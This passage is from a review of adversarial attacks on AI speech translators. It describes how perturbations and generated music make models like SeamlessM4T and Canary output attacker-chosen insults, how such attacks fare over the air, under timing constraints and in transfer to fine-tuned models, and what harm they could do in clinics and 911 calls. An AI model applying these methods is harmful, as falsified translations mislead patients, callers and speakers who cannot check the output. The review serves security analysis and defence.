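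An attacker who invents the sentence cannot use the soft-label loss of Wu and colleagues, because the victim's recording does not yield suitable probabilities for that sentence. Liu and colleagues call their method teacher forcing, which normally means giving the decoder the correct earlier words at each step. Their formula and algorithm instead use the decoder's own earlier words, so a wrong first word could disturb every later comparison.

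Computing the perturbation for several languages helps it work in languages the attacker didn't include. The encoder passes the same features to the decoder whichever language the listener chooses. A perturbation computed for English alone may exploit a peculiarity in how the decoder picks English words, so it may not work when the listener chooses Spanish. If the same features have to produce the sentence in English, Mandarin, German and French, they probably need to resemble the features of someone actually asking "Are you insane?", which the decoder can also turn into other languages.

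Liu and colleagues tested this on Seamless Large, an earlier version of SeamlessM4T. They used 12 recordings, two in each of six languages, and five target sentences, for a total of 60 attempts per output language. The table shows how many succeeded with a perturbation budget of 0.1. They did not use Spanish or Italian when calculating the perturbations.

| Languages in the calculation | English output | Spanish output | Italian output |
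|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 22 | 14 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 35 | 34 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 51 | 49 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 55 | 53 |

Adding Mandarin gained 13 successes in Spanish. Adding French, which is closely related to Spanish and Italian, gained only four more, although by then there was little room left for improvement. The larger gain from Mandarin fits the idea that the features come to represent a meaning. An unseen language unrelated to all four, such as Arabic or Korean, would be a stronger test.

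A longer calculation may explain part of the gain. The program stops once the output matches the target in every included language, so it usually runs longer with four languages than with English alone. Liu and colleagues do not report running the English-only version for as many rounds.

At the smallest budget, 0.01, the extra languages also raised the number of successes in English from 32 to 47. A longer calculation is a less likely explanation here, because the attempts that failed with English alone had presumably already reached the limit on rounds. The extra languages seem to have guided the program better, even though they added conditions to meet.

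With this method, an attacker doesn't need to know the listener's language, so one altered soundtrack could produce insulting subtitles in six languages. To use the untranslation attack, the attacker must know both the speaker's language and the listener's.

Liu and colleagues report that the result depends closely on the target language and very little on the source language, but their figures only partly support this. When they computed a separate perturbation for each target language at a budget of 0.01, the number of successes ranged from 30 to 42 out of 60 across target languages, and from 25 for Spanish speech to 43 for Mandarin across source languages. With only two recordings per source language, one difficult speaker could account for much of the gap between source languages, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out an effect of the source language.

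### Finding a wording the model prefers

An attacker who wants to insult someone rarely cares about the exact words, so Liu and colleagues change the target sentence in a step they call target cycle optimisation. They use Seamless, which also accepts text, to translate the sentence into another language and back. They repeat this through several languages and take the sentence that comes out most often as the new target.

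"Are you insane?" was reworded as "Are you crazy?", and "Shame on you" as "You should be ashamed". The model evidently produces these versions more readily, and they keep their meaning when translated into other languages, so they are easier to induce with a perturbation. In tests at all three budgets, outputs came closer to the intended meaning after this rewording, especially in Italian and Spanish.

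The evidence covers only three sentences because the other two targets came back unchanged and the team left them out of the comparison. The third replacement also shows that rewording can alter the meaning, since "You make me sick" became "You made me sick", which could refer to actual illness. This hardly matters for a crude insult, but an attacker who wanted to falsify a date or a price could not leave the wording to the model.

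The step also requires a model that can translate text. If the victim model accepts only speech, an attacker could use a separate text translator, but it might word the translation differently than the victim model would.

### What "imperceptible" means here

Liu and colleagues' measurements do not support their claim that human listeners cannot detect the audio changes at the settings where the attack works best. The table below shows results for Seamless Large with English as the only language in the calculation. PESQ is an automatic estimate of how a person would rate the quality of the altered speech compared with the original, usually from about 1 (bad) to about 4.5 (excellent). Speaker similarity compares the voice before and after the change, with 1 as a perfect match.

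| Perturbation budget | Successes out of 60 | PESQ under attack | PESQ with random noise | Speaker similarity under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 2.37 | 2.66 | 0.83 |

At a budget of 0.1, the team's default, almost nine in ten attempts succeeded, but the audio quality score (PESQ) was near the bottom of the scale. A perturbation at the smallest budget would be much harder to hear, but only 53 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the PESQ score of 2.37 still indicates a clear loss of quality. No setting combined a high success rate with a high quality score. Adding languages to the calculation considerably improved the balance between success and quality. With four languages at the smallest budget, 47 of 60 attempts succeeded in English, and PESQ was almost unchanged at 2.30.

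The team argues that its perturbations sound better than random noise of the same size because they avoid very high and very low frequencies. The PESQ scores support this at a budget of 0.5, but at 0.01 random noise scored better in every comparison. Random noise also scored slightly better at both budgets on a general measure of speaker similarity. The computed perturbations were consistently ahead only on a second similarity measure, which uses Seamless's own speaker encoder. Because that encoder comes from the family of models under attack, this measure is the least convincing substitute for human listeners.

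Random noise is a lenient standard for judging whether a change to a recording is imperceptible. Imperceptible means that a listener cannot distinguish the altered recording from the original, and a loud hiss is still perceptible even if another hiss is worse.

Twenty people also rated the recordings from 1 to 5 for how easy the speech was to understand. Their ratings fell as the perturbation grew, but stayed above those for white noise of the same energy. A 3 means that the content is understandable, and a 4 allows for minor defects, so a recording with an obvious hiss could earn either. Liu and colleagues conclude that most perturbations at the default budget do not significantly affect how people perceive the content. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that listeners can't hear the perturbations.

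When the attack worked, it replaced the original message thoroughly. At a budget of 0.1, the average similarity between the new output and the original translation was 0.03, about the same as for unrelated sentences on the team's measure. At a budget of 0.01, the average was 0.22, presumably because much of the original meaning survived in the failed attempts.

The team computed a new perturbation for each of the other models and got broadly similar results. At the default budget, between 49 and 57 of 60 attempts succeeded on each of the other three Seamless models. The models differed more at the smallest budget, where 44 attempts succeeded on the medium-sized model and 25 on the second version of SeamlessM4T.

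By contrast, allowing more noise made almost no difference on NVIDIA's Canary with English alone. Only four of ten attempts succeeded at a budget of 0.5, four at 0.1 and three at 0.01. Including all four of Canary's languages raised the number of successes in English to ten, ten and eight at the same budgets. The difficulty was apparently finding a suitable perturbation rather than the limit on its size.

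### A sentence hidden in music

Speech translation models sometimes output sentences when the input is only music. Liu and colleagues noticed this and built a second attack on it, using a music generator to produce a piece that the translator turns into a sentence the attacker chose.

The generator is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until music remains. A text description sets the style, while chords and a beat guide the structure. Different starting noise produces a different piece, so the attacker can search a vast number of similar-sounding pieces.

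The program generates a piece, runs the translator on it and computes how far the output is from "Are you insane?" It then traces this error back through the translator and every step of the generator. It uses the result to adjust the starting noise and the parts of the generator that interpret the chords and the beat, leaving the text description unchanged and never editing the finished audio directly. The generator then generates the piece again, and the process repeats until the translator outputs the sentence or the program reaches its limit.

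Because the generator produces every version, the result should still sound like music, and the attacker doesn't need to limit its volume. An extra term in the loss keeps the starting noise close to the kind the generator normally receives. Music is unlike the speech the translator learned from, so the translator may favour the target words only slightly, and a small disturbance could reverse the choice. A second extra term therefore rewards high raw scores for the target words.

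Liu and colleagues added five milder sentences for this test, such as "This is ridiculous" and "Stop bothering me", bringing the total to ten targets. The table shows how many of the ten succeeded when the team fed the music to the translator as a digital file.

| Translator and languages in the calculation | English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless Large: English | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
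| Seamless Large: English, Mandarin, German, French | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Canary: English | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Canary: English, French, German, Spanish | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The pattern is similar to that of the perturbations. Spanish was an unseen language in every row except the last. The other three Seamless models produced nine or ten successes in English. Musical style also made little difference, with nine successes for techno, ten for classical and eight for orchestral music.

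These samples are very small. Nine successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, so the differences between models and styles may well be due to chance. The improvement from adding languages is more credible because it appears in both models and in the larger perturbation experiment.

All the targets are common phrases of three to seven words. Such phrases probably appear often in the translators' training data, and a model given music as input may tend to output them anyway. Whether music could produce a specific false statement, such as a changed flight number, remains untested.

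In the digital tests, nobody speaks over the music, so the attack adds a sentence where there was none, for example in the subtitles during a video's opening titles. Changing the translation of someone speaking over the music is a different and probably harder task. For use through a loudspeaker, the team included recorded speech in the calculation to make the music more robust, and this version worked about half the time.

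The listening test measured how much the music annoyed people. Its scale runs from wanting to turn the music off immediately to feeling no noticeable impact, and the comparison was with white noise of equal energy, which almost any tune would beat. Liu and colleagues take the high ratings as proof that the music is imperceptible, but everyone can hear it. It is inconspicuous only where people expect music, and the study did not test it in such a setting.

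### How much of this was new

Earlier attacks on speech systems had also used music. The web page *Audio Adversarial Examples* presents a four-second clip from an existing recording of a Bach cello suite, altered so that a speech recognition model transcribes it as "speech can be embedded in music". *Adversarial Music* (2019) used a synthesiser to create sounds that stopped Amazon's Alexa from recognising its wake word. When played over the air, the sounds reduced the detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, from 92.5 to 11.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues claim only to be the first to use a music generation model for such an attack, and neither earlier attack used one.

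In the preprint, last revised in March 2025, Liu and colleagues present their work as the first investigation of adversarial attacks on speech translation. What appears to be a later abstract by Liu and co-authors describes the perturbation attack as an adaptation of techniques from speech recognition, and claims only to be the first to apply them to translation. This is a fairer description, since the loss and the capped perturbation both have precedents in speech recognition. The later abstract still calls the changes to the audio imperceptible.

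### Compared with making it output the wrong language

The untargeted attack that Wu and colleagues tried first often produced a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues chose a different sentence as the target output, and little of the original meaning survived. An attacker can therefore change the meaning, provided they specify the new one.

Making the translator say a sentence the attacker chose seems harder than making it repeat the source language. The words of an unrelated sentence do not start with fairly high scores, and after "Are you", nothing makes "insane" a particularly likely next word.

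The success rates also suggest that making the translator say a chosen meaning is harder than stopping it from translating, although the two studies are difficult to compare. On the second version of SeamlessM4T, the untranslation attack succeeded 93 per cent of the time with a budget of 0.01. The chosen-meaning attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time at the same nominal budget and 90 per cent at 0.1. But Wu and colleagues' budget doesn't count the background music they added, which may itself have disturbed the translation. To measure how much harder the chosen meaning is, someone would have to run both attacks on the same recordings with the same limit on the total added sound.

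Choosing the translator's sentence takes more effort than making it output the wrong language, but it lets the attacker attribute words to the speaker that they never said. Wrong-language output can stop a conversation, but it cannot make one participant appear to insult the other. Whether the deception works would depend on the setting, since a listener may wonder why a friendly speaker has suddenly become abusive.

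The length of the output could also reveal the attack. The chosen sentence replaces the entire translation, so half a minute of speech would come out as three words of English. An attacker could avoid this by using the correct translation as the target and changing a single word, such as "Tuesday" to "Thursday". The same loss would work, and the perturbation might be smaller because most of the target words would already be probable. Liu and colleagues tested only complete replacements.

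## From a prepared file to a live conversation

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in which a program added the attacker's sound to a digital file, so the model received exactly the numbers the attacker had computed. In a conversation, the sound has to travel from a loudspeaker through a room to a microphone and arrive at the right moment, and software may process it before it reaches the model. Wu et al. and Liu et al. each ran one playback experiment, and both attacks worked less often than with digital files.

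### What happens between the loudspeaker and the model

In open space, sound pressure halves each time the distance from the source doubles, a drop of 6 decibels. Moving a phone from 50 centimetres to 2 metres away would weaken the sound by 12 decibels, although reflections from the walls make the loss smaller indoors. Distance also delays the sound by about 3 milliseconds per metre, or 47 samples at 16,000 samples a second. An attacker therefore can't line up a perturbation with someone's speech sample by sample.

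Echoes change the sound's waveform. If δ is the attacker's sound, s the speech as it reaches the microphone and v the background noise, the microphone records approximately

r[n] = s[n] + Σₖ h[k] δ[n − k] + v[n].

The numbers h[k] are the room's impulse response, which describes how strong each echo of a single click would be and how many samples late it would arrive. Suppose there is one echo, half as strong as the direct sound and 160 samples (10 milliseconds) late. The attacker has computed a value of −0.03 for one sample, and the value 160 samples earlier was 0.10. The microphone receives −0.03 + 0.05 = 0.02, so this sample pushes the model in the wrong direction. A real room adds thousands of echoes, and the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies more than others.

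Attackers can prepare for differences in room acoustics by simulating many rooms and minimising the average loss across them, a technique called expectation over transformation. The resulting sound depends less on exact sample values, but it is harder to find because it has to work under many conditions at once.

Software can change the sound further. Phones and meeting programs commonly suppress steady noise, adjust the volume and compress the audio. They also try to remove their own loudspeaker's output from the microphone signal. Engineers tune these steps to preserve speech, so the processing may weaken a burst of noise or a piece of music. Neither playback experiment is described as sending the sound through a meeting program or a translation app.

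### A second of noise after the speaker

Wu and colleagues tested their universal untranslation sound in a meeting room measuring 4.5 by 8 metres. Volunteers spoke English sentences of their choice at about 60 decibels. After a volunteer finished, an attacker one metre away played the one-second sound on a smartphone, and a Sony voice recorder captured both the speech and the sound.

| Level of the attacker's sound | Compared with the speech | Compared with the room noise (43 dB) | Success rate |
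|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 10 dB quieter | 7 dB louder | 0% |
| 60 dB | equally loud | 17 dB louder | 10% |
| 70 dB | 10 dB louder | 27 dB louder | 40% |

The best result required a sound with about three times the pressure of the speaker's voice. Most people would perceive it as roughly twice as loud, and everyone in the room would hear it. Even the loudest playback was far less successful than appending such sounds digitally, which worked on about three-quarters of the Common Voice recordings.

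Noise probably explains part of the drop at lower volumes. At 50 decibels, the attacker's sound had only a little more than twice the pressure of the room noise, so the noise would have obscured many of its details. The paper does not specify where the team measured the levels or how far the recorder was from the phone. If the recorder was close to the volunteer's mouth, the attacker's sound may have reached it below the reported level.

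The paper does not give the number of trials either. All three rates are multiples of ten, so there may have been as few as ten trials at each volume. In that case, four successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The experiment shows that the attack can work through the air, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often.

Wu and colleagues did not optimise the sound for playback, and they expect a more advanced design to do better. This is plausible because simulating echoes and noise while calculating the sound is an established technique. But the test left out some difficulties of a real conversation. The voice recorder captured everything, so no translator had to detect when the sentence was over.

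### Music in a small room

To prepare their music for playback, Liu and colleagues mixed it with a random passage from an English audiobook in each round of the calculation and sometimes added echoes measured in real rooms. They then added a little white noise before passing the result to the translator. They played the finished music through a consumer loudspeaker in a 4.37 by 2.35 metre room, with the recording device 50 centimetres away. The table shows how many of 60 trials produced the chosen meaning in each output language.

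| Translator and recording device | English | French | German | Spanish | Mandarin | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless Large, microphone | 31 | 33 | 38 | 27 | 34 | 29 |
| Seamless Large, iPhone 12 | 28 | 34 | 38 | 25 | 35 | 33 |
| Canary, microphone | 27 | 47 | 30 | 36 | – | – |
| Canary, iPhone 12 | 29 | 38 | 34 | 41 | – | – |

Across all conditions, 667 of 1,200 trials (56 per cent) succeeded. The recording device made almost no difference to the totals, which is some evidence that the attack does not depend on a particular microphone. However, the devices were always half a metre from the loudspeaker, and the paper gives neither the playback volume nor results for any other distance or room.

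Each set of 60 trials used only six pieces of music, which the team played repeatedly. The results are therefore better evidence about those six pieces than about adversarial music in general. They also don't show whether every piece worked about half the time or some worked nearly always and others hardly ever. In the second case, an attacker could test the pieces at home and keep the best ones.

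Liu and colleagues do not mention anyone speaking while the music played. The program had included speech in its simulations, but the experiment may have tested only music in an otherwise quiet room. If so, it shows that music can make a translator output an insult when nobody is speaking, but not that it can replace the translation of someone who is talking, which is what an attacker at a conference would usually want.

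The music succeeded more often than Wu and colleagues' sound, but this is weak evidence about which attack is stronger. For the music, the loudspeaker was closer, the calculation allowed for echoes, and there was probably no speech playing at the same time.

### When the translator decides that a sentence is over

A translator that waits for a complete sentence has to detect when the sentence ends. Many systems use endpoint detection, which closes the recording after a set period of silence. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) notes that speech recognition products typically take between several hundred milliseconds and nearly a second to close it. An attacker who wants to append a sound has to start within that interval.

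Suppose the software closes the recording after 0.7 seconds of silence, and the attacker's phone starts playing a one-second sound 0.3 seconds after the last word. The model receives the whole sound if the software classifies it as speech and keeps recording. If the software classifies it as background noise, the recording closes on schedule and the model receives only the first 0.4 seconds. Half-second sounds rarely worked even in the digital tests by Wu and colleagues. A longer sound cut off partway through would probably do no better, because the program that generated it had relied on the missing part.

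If the attacker starts too late, the software may treat the sound as a separate utterance and translate the previous sentence normally. If the attacker starts too early, the sound overlaps with the speech, which the program did not account for when computing the sound. Some translation apps also let users end a recording by tapping a button, which could leave an attacker no time to play the sound.

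### Translation that starts before the sentence ends

Simultaneous translation makes the timing harder still. The translator follows a policy that determines when it has heard enough to produce the next word. One simple policy, called wait-k, starts after k words of speech and then produces one word for each new word it hears. If the spoken sentence has N words, the translator needs to have heard

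g(t) = min(k + t − 1, N)

of them before it produces word number t. Systems that work directly on audio usually count short stretches of sound instead of words. Adaptive policies vary the wait and hold back when the next word is still uncertain.

The following invented timeline applies two wait-k policies to "Vous avez très bien fait", spoken at a steady 0.4 seconds per word. It ignores computing time.

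| Time | What the microphone picks up | Output with k = 2 | Output with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | Vous | – | – |
| 0.8 s | avez | You | – |
| 1.2 s | très | did | – |
| 1.6 s | bien | very | You |
| 2.0 s | fait | well | did |
| 2.0–3.0 s | the attacker's sound | already complete | "very well" still to come |

With k = 2, the translation is complete before the attacker's sound begins. But the short wait forces the translator to guess when it outputs "did", because "Vous avez très" could also continue with "faim" ("You are very hungry"). With k = 4, half the translation is still to come when the sound begins, so the sound might affect it.

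Even then, the words already produced would make the attack harder, because the model tends to continue in the language it started in, which here is English. The sound would have to make the decoder switch languages partway through.

This is an inference, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report testing simultaneous translation. The Seamless family includes a streaming model, but neither team attacked it.

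Early output offers less protection the further the translator lags behind the speaker. With a lag of a few seconds, as in Google's live translator, a two-second sentence and the sound appended to it might both end before the first translated word. In a speech lasting half a minute, most of the translation would have reached the listener by the time the appended sound played. Short turns may therefore be more exposed than long ones. Spoken output can't be changed once the listener has heard it, but some captioning systems revise text already on the screen as more audio arrives, so a late sound could also corrupt earlier captions.

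Sounds placed before the speech, like those Raina and Gales used to change Whisper's task, avoid the problem of arriving too late. But the attacker would have to predict when the victim will start talking, or play the sound during every pause. Raina and Gales tested their sounds only on digital files.

Music can play throughout a meeting, so the attacker doesn't have to react to anyone. But a simultaneous translator processes the audio in segments, which may not start and end with the piece that the program optimised. A segment containing only the middle of the piece might not produce the chosen sentence.

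### Computing a sound while someone is speaking

Wu and colleagues' program is too slow to compute a sound for a particular sentence during a conversation. Xie and colleagues developed a faster method that uses the beginning of an utterance to produce a perturbation for what comes next.

The Semantic Gambit attack first records one to four seconds of speech and transcribes it. A language model, Llama 3 8B, then predicts up to 15 tokens of the rest of the sentence. A small neural network combines the recorded sound with the text and generates three seconds of perturbation to cover the next part of the speech. Because the network learned during training which perturbations cause errors, it can generate one in a few milliseconds, without hundreds of rounds of adjustment.

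Xie and colleagues tested the attack on Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, using English audiobooks. The perturbation's amplitude was about a tenth of the speech's. At its most effective, the attack raised the word error rate from 2.05 to 35.63 per cent. The team's version of an earlier live attack that used only sound raised it to 12.23 per cent.

That best case assumes the perturbation begins the instant the attacker stops listening. On a powerful graphics processor, the full process took 0.56 to 0.73 seconds, almost all of it spent on the language model's prediction. The tests with a delay are therefore more realistic. The table gives word error rates averaged over the four listening times.

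| Delay before the perturbation starts | Sound and predicted text (%) | Sound only, same network (%) | Universal sound computed in advance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| 1 second | 17.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 |

With a delay of half a second or more, error rates ranged from 11 to 21 per cent, depending on the setting. The attack still increased errors considerably, but it lost most of its advantage over simpler methods. A faster language model would shorten the delay and might restore some of that advantage.

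The predicted text evidently helps the network without having to match what the speaker says, so it may not help in the way the team first supposed. When Xie and colleagues replaced it with the recogniser's transcript of the words actually spoken, the best setting produced an error rate of only 23.53 per cent. If the attack worked by correctly anticipating the speaker, the transcript should have made it stronger.

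Conversational speech would leave this attack little time. In a two-second sentence such as "Vous avez très bien fait", the attack would need one second to listen and about 0.7 seconds to compute, leaving 0.3 seconds of speech to disturb. Xie and colleagues tested only utterances long enough to contain the listening time, the delay and the full three seconds of perturbation. The attack disrupted the shorter of these most, because the perturbation covered a larger share of them. With the strongest setting, the median error rate was 93.3 per cent for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2 per cent for longer ones.

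In a long speech, the attacker would also have to stop the perturbation now and then to listen again, since it interferes with their own recording. The experiment did not test this. It also added all perturbations digitally, so the effect of room acoustics is unknown.

The study did not test translation. In a cascaded system built on the same recogniser, the attack would probably produce a poor or false sentence in the right language. To keep the output in the source language, an attacker would have to train the network against a model that can translate and give it a different goal, such as the one Wu and colleagues use.

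### From public models to closed translators

To disrupt a commercial translator, an attacker would usually have to prepare the sound on another model and hope that it also works on the translator. The results for speech recognition suggest that its success depends heavily on how closely the two models are related.

Xie and colleagues tried their perturbations on models that the network had not trained against. On HuBERT, which resembles Wav2Vec 2.0 in design, the error rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 9 and 19 per cent without a delay. On a small Whisper model, four versions of the attack left the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4 per cent. The team suggests that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to compensate for damaged sound. SeamlessM4T's decoder also takes earlier words into account, so it may resist transferred perturbations too,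 but an attack trained directly on such a model could do much better.

Transfer works far better when the closed model was built from a public one. Companies often fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and keep the resulting parameters secret. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with four public speech recognition models, including two versions of Whisper. They fine-tuned each on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then computed perturbations using only the original public model, without querying the fine-tuned one.

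The perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. The average was about 136 per cent on the public models for which the team had computed the perturbations, so fine-tuning offered some protection, but not enough to keep the transcripts usable. Models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech were still vulnerable. The perturbations were fairly quiet, changing no sample by more than about 1/22 of the speech's average level.

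However, Nafez and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each recording and counted any transcription error as damage. An attack on translation has a narrower goal, which is to make the system output either the source language or a particular sentence. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that found targeted attacks unlikely to transfer between real speech recognition systems. The untranslation attack might transfer more easily than one that forces a particular sentence, because its goal is easier to reach. To test this, someone would need to compute the sound on SeamlessM4T and play it to a fine-tuned version or to another translator.

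Licences affect which products an attacker could reach in this way. A company that respects SeamlessM4T's non-commercial licence would not sell a translator built on it. Whisper's licence permits commercial use, so a product is more likely to be built on Whisper. The parameters of Gemini 3 Pro, the basis of Google's live translator, are not public, so an attacker would have no closely related model to compute the attack on.

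Chen and colleagues transferred their hidden instructions to commercial voice agents, but those agents worked as assistants rather than translators. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a commercial translator or documented an attack on people using any translator outside an experiment. Wu and colleagues informed Meta of their findings but do not report a response.

Users could easily mistake a real attack for a malfunction, because someone who receives French instead of English would probably blame the software or the connection. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the original audio to remove the suspicious sound and check whether the model then translates the sentence into English.

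## Who is harmed when a translator fails

A listener who receives output in the source language knows at once that the translation has stopped, but the speaker may not. If the output goes to the listener's earphones or screen, the speaker cannot check it and will probably keep talking until the listener interrupts. Even if a phone plays the output aloud, the speaker hears their own words repeated and could assume that the device has recognized their speech correctly.

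Both people can miss a fluent but false translation, because the speaker can't judge the English and the listener doesn't know what the speaker meant. Only someone who understands both languages can compare the translation with the original, and people with such a companion have less need of a translator. A wrong dose, date or body part will rarely arouse suspicion because, unlike a sudden insult, it is something the speaker could easily have said.

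### How people notice and repair mistakes

People often misunderstand each other, and they have routines for fixing it, which linguists call repair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which somebody started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute medical consultation would contain about seven repairs.

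Linguists distinguish four types of conversational repair by who points out the problem and who fixes it. A speaker may correct their own slip, or hesitate until the listener supplies the missing word. A listener may ask "Sorry?" and get a repetition, or correct the speaker. With a translator in between, speakers can correct their own slips, but not a mistake that appears only in the English output. Listeners cannot supply the right word if they don't know what the speaker meant. They can ask for a repetition, but only if something seems wrong, and the request has to go through the same translator. If an attacker's sound is still playing, the translator may get the repeated sentence wrong too.

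The survey also found that people organise repair in much the same way whatever caused the problem, so a speaker learns little from "Sorry?" about what went wrong. A French speaker who hears it will probably repeat the sentence more slowly, as they would in a noisy room, without suspecting a problem with the English output. The same paper cites Suchman's 1987 work on how unequal access to information obstructs repair. Every translated conversation has this problem, since each participant understands only one side.

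Studies suggest that most translation users have no good way to check what they receive. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) compared how bilingual and non-bilingual people relied on translations that were either clumsy or wrong in meaning. The non-bilingual users relied on the translations too much because they had no strategy for evaluating them and did not know what else to do, rather than because they had great confidence in them. After experiencing the effects of an error during the study, they reconsidered how much to rely on such translations in future. That experience offers little protection against a fluent but false sentence, because users can only learn from errors they discover.

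According to *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), incomplete or unnatural output is often the easiest sign of an error for users to detect. Output in the wrong language is an extreme case, whereas a chosen-meaning attack aims to produce a complete and natural sentence. The paper also notes that attempts to help users, such as showing them an estimate of the translation's quality, have affected their reliance inconsistently, partly depending on how fluent the translation was.

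Professionals can also misjudge a translated conversation. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack et al., 2026) cites research on live consultations with voice translators. Health professionals reported achieving their goal in more than 80 per cent of the consultations, but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54 per cent. Feinberg and colleagues take the gap as a sign that clinicians may overestimate their success, though it could also mean that many consultations were awkward but good enough. Neither figure required anyone to check the translations.

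This research concerns ordinary errors, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would react to an attack. The listening tests by Wu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues don't provide direct evidence either, because no participant had to decide during a conversation whether to believe a manipulated translation. Research on ordinary use is also at an early stage. *Ouvia* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the usability of speech translation in realistic situations, notes that studies based on users' needs still only partly cover speech translation.

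### Hospitals and clinics

Doctors and nurses already use general-purpose translation apps with patients. Feinberg and colleagues describe Google Translate as the dominant tool in free and volunteer clinics, which often serve refugees and immigrants and have little money for interpreters.

In early 2026 the team tested the app's voice mode on 14 passages from recorded outpatient appointments. An investigator read each English passage into an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English originals then translated everything back into English, and two researchers marked the differences. A clinician who did not know which versions came from the app decided which differences mattered medically.

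| Language | Passages with a clinically significant error, app (of 14) | Passages with a clinically significant error, interpreter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |

Overall, 33.3 per cent of the app's translations contained such an error, compared with 4.8 per cent of the interpreters'. In one case, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning". The original was probably an instruction to take a medicine daily, and a patient given the second version might take it at the wrong times or not at all. The mistranslation is grammatical and calm in tone, so neither the doctor nor the patient would have had reason to question it.

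The app made at least one serious error in every third passage, not every third sentence. The passages averaged 78.5 words, or roughly half a minute of speech. The sample is small, and a difficult passage counts six times because the team used the same 14 passages in every language. The results for interpreters depend heavily on individuals. The Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four serious errors and did hardly better than the app. In the other five languages, the interpreters made one serious error in 70 passages and the app made 24.

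The gap was smaller on a looser measure of linguistic accuracy, at 33.3 per cent for the app and 20.2 per cent for the interpreters. This comparison is less reliable because one researcher assessed the app and the other assessed the interpreters, so part of the difference could be due to one being stricter. The paper also lists eight clinically wrong passages in Burmese but only four linguistically wrong ones, even though the clinician reviewed only passages that already had a linguistic error. This may be because the linguistic count leaves out passages that were only partly wrong.

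Feinberg and colleagues tested only the doctor's side of the conversation. A mistake in translating the patient's side could misstate a symptom or an allergy, but they did not measure how often that happens. They also had no separate category for output in the wrong language.

Text translation has done better in some languages. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpretation in healthcare, describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on written discharge instructions. More than 90 per cent of sentences in Spanish and Chinese had no error that could affect the patient's understanding. In Russian, the figure was about 89 per cent for GPT-4 and 80 per cent for Google Translate, and up to 6 per cent of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4. The input was written, so these figures exclude speech recognition errors.

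Hospitals can't assume a translation tool that works in one language will work in another. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites a study in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese. Its own results for Chinese and Japanese were promising, but it advises hospitals not to replace professional interpreters with such tools.

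Human interpreters are the standard of care in US medicine, but they are often hard to get. *Evaluating LingualAI*, a test of a medical translation system, mentions primary care, rural areas and urgent appointments as settings where access is limited. If a translator starts repeating the source language during a routine appointment, the staff can usually phone an interpreter or reschedule. The patient loses time and perhaps a day's wages, but the same delay during a stroke could cause lasting harm.

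Court records give some idea of what failed communication can cost, though they do not involve automatic translation. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2024) cites a study of 35 US malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part. Damages, settlements and legal fees came to more than $5 million. In 32 of the cases, the providers did not use competent interpreters, and in 12 they relied on relatives or friends, including two children.

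Many patients who get a machine translation would otherwise have had a relative interpreting or nobody, so an error rate of one passage in three may still be an improvement. *Beyond translation* cites evidence that any organised language assistance improves comprehension compared with improvised efforts. It also reports that patients often feel reassured by imperfect AI interpretation, while clinicians worry about mistakes. But patients who feel understood are less likely to question the translation.

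### Emergency calls

Emergency (911) call centres in the US have begun to use automatic speech translation. CBS News' *AI-powered 911 technology changing emergency response across metro Atlanta* describes RapidSOS, a platform used by several centres in Georgia, including those in Atlanta and Cobb County. According to officials, it can handle dozens of voice translations at once. Nationally, Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42 per cent of 911 centres are using, testing or considering AI of some kind, so the share that translates calls automatically must be lower. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed named translation as one of the routine tasks centres should start with.

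The main argument for automatic translation is speed. 911Translate (2026), which offers a free service to every 911 centre, claims that a telephone interpreter takes two to ten minutes to join a call and that its own system starts in less than a second. The company has an interest in making interpreters look slow, but even two minutes is a long time for someone who has stopped breathing. Its service joins the call like a third participant and automatically detects the caller's language, so it depends on the same kind of component that Olivier and Raj attacked in Whisper.

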